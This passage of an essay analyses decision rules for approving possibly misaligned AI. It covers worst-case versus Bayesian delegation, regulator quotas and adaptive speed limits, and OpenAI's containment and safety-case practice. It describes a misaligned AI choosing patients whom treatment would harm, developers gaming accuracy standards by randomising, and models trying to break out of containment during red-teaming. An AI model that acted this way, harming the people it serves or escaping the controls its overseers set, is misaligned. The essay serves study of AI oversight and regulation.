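| 0.3 | 14% | 0.14 | −0.06 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

The limit makes it harder for a misaligned AI to find patients whom the treatment would harm, while an aligned AI can still find some who are sure to benefit. A designer who gives equal weight to the aligned and misaligned cases gains 0 from the AI in the first row and 0.05 in the third.

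Fudenberg and Liang prove that this kind of asymmetry is optimal. Where treatment usually fails, the designer may limit how strongly the information can point to failure but never how strongly it can point to success. Where treatment usually works, the opposite is true. The designer relies on the AI most readily in groups where treatment works about half the time. In their example, a hospital has three age groups, in which 52, 70 and 10 per cent of patients need the treatment. With the best choice of information, the hospital relies on the AI until the weight on the worst case reaches about 0.96 in the first group, 0.71 in the second and 0.56 in the third.

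At a weight of 1, the hospital still ignores the AI in every group. Limiting the information doesn't help a pure maxmin designer, who still can't rule out a misalignment probability of 1, but limiting that probability would. If the designer is sure that the probability is at most 0.1, and the laboratory results show exactly who will benefit, then letting the AI choose 40 per cent of the group guarantees 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. This calculation is an inference from the general theory of bounded ambiguity, and Fudenberg and Liang don't prove that any real evaluator could justify the 0.1 limit.

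In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI reports predictions instead of choosing patients. The designer can limit the damage by restricting how many patients the report can affect. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 per cent. A trial release to a small share of users might limit harm in much the same way, as long as harm to those users can't spread.

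Both versions assume that the AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and that the designer decides only once. Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens if the designer can learn about the AI's alignment from early decisions, at the risk of early harm. General results about robust contracts don't fill this gap. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes that Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result assumes that no action could severely harm the person offering the contract. AISI doesn't want to make that assumption about AI agents, and lists the trade-off between harm and usefulness as an open problem.

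### How a Bayesian would decide

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs. For example, an investor may use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees. In the paper's model, a Bayesian principal weighs an agent's alignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the decisions and options available to the agent.

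In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it closed. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so she leaves it closed. Bob learns one of the amounts that is not in the box, but he values money by its square root, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 as 15. If Alice lets Bob decide, she gains $22.92 on average by our calculation. An adviser with Bob's information and Alice's values would earn her $29.17. Bob's values therefore cost her about $6, but delegating to him is still better than deciding alone. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee and conclude that she should still delegate. Their scoring method favours Bob, but if Alice cares about expected money, she should refuse any flat fee above $22.92.

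Delegating every possible decision is much more demanding, and Herrmann and colleagues prove that it requires near-perfect alignment. Roughly, if Alice learned exactly what Bob believed and valued, she would have to agree with his preference between any two actions. Otherwise, there would be some decision she would rather make herself. This suggests certifying a system for particular uses rather than for everything, though that is an inference, since the theorem concerns one person and one agent.

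These results don't contradict Fudenberg and Liang's, because Bob wants roughly what Alice wants, whereas a misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model wants the opposite of what the designer wants. The Bayesian approach also requires a probability for each type of agent. In the treatment example, with perfectly informative laboratory results, a Bayesian would let the AI choose patients if the probability of misalignment was below one half. That rule is easy to apply if everyone agrees the probability is 1 per cent, but if estimates run from 1 to 60 per cent, different people will reach different answers. This kind of disagreement was the original reason for considering a worst-case rule.

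Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could also learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results. They add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since a single mistake may then do too much harm.

### Would developers still produce evidence?

If an evaluator will refuse a system whatever the tests show, its developer has no reason to pay for tests. A floor on the probability of safety avoids permanent refusal, but the developer's incentives then depend on how high the floor is.

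In the earlier high-stakes example, a system had to pass 65 tests if the floor was 0.1, 88 if it was 0.01 and 110 if it was 0.001. Suppose each test costs the developer 1, certification is worth 100, and the developer is sure that the system will pass. The developer runs 65 tests in the first case and 88 in the second. In the third, the tests would cost more than certification is worth, so the developer runs none. Making the standard stricter therefore produces more evidence up to a point, and none beyond it. This is again an inference from the general theory, but it suggests that an evaluator who wants evidence should choose a standard that the developer of a good system can afford to meet, or help pay for the tests.

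Evaluators may also have less use for what developers tell them. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study a principal who judges by the worst case and relies on reports from a better-informed agent. They prove that if the least the agent ever wants is at least as much as the most the principal ever wants, the principal should take one fixed action and ignore the reports. Their paper isn't about AI, but a developer who always wants a wider release than the regulator does would be in a similar position. The result applies only to reports that the regulator can't verify, so it gives regulators a reason to demand test records and access to the model instead of assurances.

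*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also warns that developers can easily game a worst-case standard, such as one based on accuracy in the worst-served group, by randomising. Suppose a rule requires 70 per cent accuracy in each of two groups. One model is 90 per cent accurate for the first group and 55 per cent for the second, and another model has the opposite pattern. Neither meets the standard, but choosing between them at random for each user gives 72.5 per cent in both groups. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms treat this hedging as desirable. A regulator who wanted to exclude both models would need a different rule.

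### When the developer learns privately

Evaluators have options besides approval and refusal. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who can limit how far a developer takes a new technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its development can't be reversed. The regulator and the developer start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial. The developer privately learns more as development proceeds, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Whatever the evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would want, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm.

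The regulator chooses a tax schedule and judges it by its worst case over everything the developer might learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from charging a fixed fee for taking part and setting a quota that development can't exceed, with no further tax below the quota.

Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, developing it to scale L gains L for both the developer and society. If it is harmful, the developer loses L and society loses L + L². Without regulation, a developer who learned nothing would develop it to the maximum scale. Society's expected payoff is −14 if that maximum is 10 and −1,940 if it is 100, and it falls without limit as the maximum grows.

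A tax on each unit of development isn't enough. At 0.7 per unit, a developer who learned nothing would stop at once. But early results might raise the developer's probability that the technology is safe from 0.8 to 0.86, which would make development profitable again. If this happened 93 per cent of the time, and otherwise the developer discovered that the technology was harmful and stopped, society's expected payoff at a maximum scale of 100 would be about −1,170, even including the tax revenue. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that the worst case often involves bad news that might arrive at any time, so each period without it makes the developer more confident. A hard quota stops the developer from going too far as this confidence grows.

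In the example, the best quota is a scale of 3 with a fee of 1.8, which guarantees the regulator a payoff of 1.8. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing, and 1.8 is the best payoff in that case. The guarantee holds because, under this policy, learning can only help the regulator. If the developer receives bad news and stops early, the regulator would have wanted to stop as well, and the quota still applies after good news.

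Koh and Sanguanmoo also answer the objection that robust regulation would stop progress forever, which they call "a different kind of tragedy". If the regulator is also learning, the best quota rises or falls with the regulator's confidence. A regulator who can't assess the technology has no basis for raising the quota, so the result is also an argument for expertise in government.

However, the regulator in this model has a single probability that the technology is beneficial, and applies the worst-case rule only to what the developer might learn. If the regulator also included zero among the possible values of that probability, the maxmin quota would be zero. The theorem supports worst-case reasoning about a developer's private knowledge, but not about whether the technology is dangerous.

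### Speed limits that need no commitment

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time as a source of information. People can learn about a technology by using it more widely, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely the technology is used.

The best policy is now an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that changes with the regulator's information. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. In the example above, if the regulator ignores revenue and believes in the last period that the technology is beneficial with probability 0.8, the cap is 1.5. If that probability has risen to 0.9, the cap is 4. Caps in earlier periods also depend on what the regulator expects to learn. If the news is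 bad, the regulator can't undo past development, but it can stop further growth.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best guarantee whatever the developer learns, and also when the regulator is unsure which preferences, within a broad class, the developer has. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee under both kinds of uncertainty. Under a time-consistent policy, the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well with every possible developer and better with some. A government can therefore carry out the policy without binding its successors.

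By contrast, Auster and colleagues' decision-maker might not keep to a plan, because the worst prior changed during the search. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator avoids this problem because it has a single belief about the danger and updates it by Bayes' rule. A regulator with a set of priors about the danger might well want to abandon its own speed limit, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

A speed limit also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that this idea is common among leading AI developers and show that their results still hold when a harmful technology can become beneficial over time.

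### Who should set the limits?

Every version of the worst-case rule requires someone to decide which possibilities to leave out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* warns that a badly chosen set of probabilities could make weak standards seem legitimate. A developer could then present its approved system as if it had passed a worst-case test.

Supporters can reply that the alternatives have the same problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certification method that doesn't use a prior for the system's safety, but the authority still has to set the acceptable failure rate and the range of variation in wording, format and noise that the system must handle. The paper says that engineering alone can't determine either, and recommends setting both publicly in advance.

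Publishing the limits in advance makes it harder for a developer or evaluator to adjust them to get the answer they want, but the limits may still be wrong.

### What happens in practice?

OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous their capabilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested GPT-6 Astra "may meet" this threshold, and described how it was strengthening its safeguards. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it.

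Precautionary classification, which acts on a possible danger before the evidence is complete, is weak evidence that a company follows a worst-case rule, because a Bayesian might do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. Suppose a dangerous model without monitoring would do 100 times as much harm as the monitoring costs, and monitoring would prevent that harm. A Bayesian would then use it whenever the probability of danger was above 1 per cent. Precautionary classification also differs from refusal, since it leads to stronger safeguards and not necessarily to a ban.

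OpenAI's later practice, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), uses worst-case reasoning only in part. The company says it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is close to worst-case reasoning, because the containment is supposed to work even if the model is an adversary. Such reasoning seems easiest to defend here, because the precautions take time and computing power but don't require giving up the model, and an escape might be impossible to reverse.

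Decisions about wider use are less like maxmin. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and it has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants approval, as a worst-case rule does. But OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, not whether release would be better than refusal under every credible prior. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on its alignment, which a pure worst-case evaluator would not do. OpenAI also judges its own models, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, so the party that wants approval has a large say in setting the limits.

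In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal that is closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's policies. He suggested that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he acknowledged that developers use different test data and that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to what a model can do. His limit resembles a hard quota that rises when monitoring improves.

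A week later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) that these limits would move as safety measures and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This is similar to an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model sets the cap using its own information, whereas much of the evidence here would come from the developers.

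Governments already use regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a new product on a limited scale under supervision. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret their quota as the boundary of a sandbox. This gives sandboxes a worst-case justification, provided that regulators enforce the boundary and move it only in response to what they have learned themselves.
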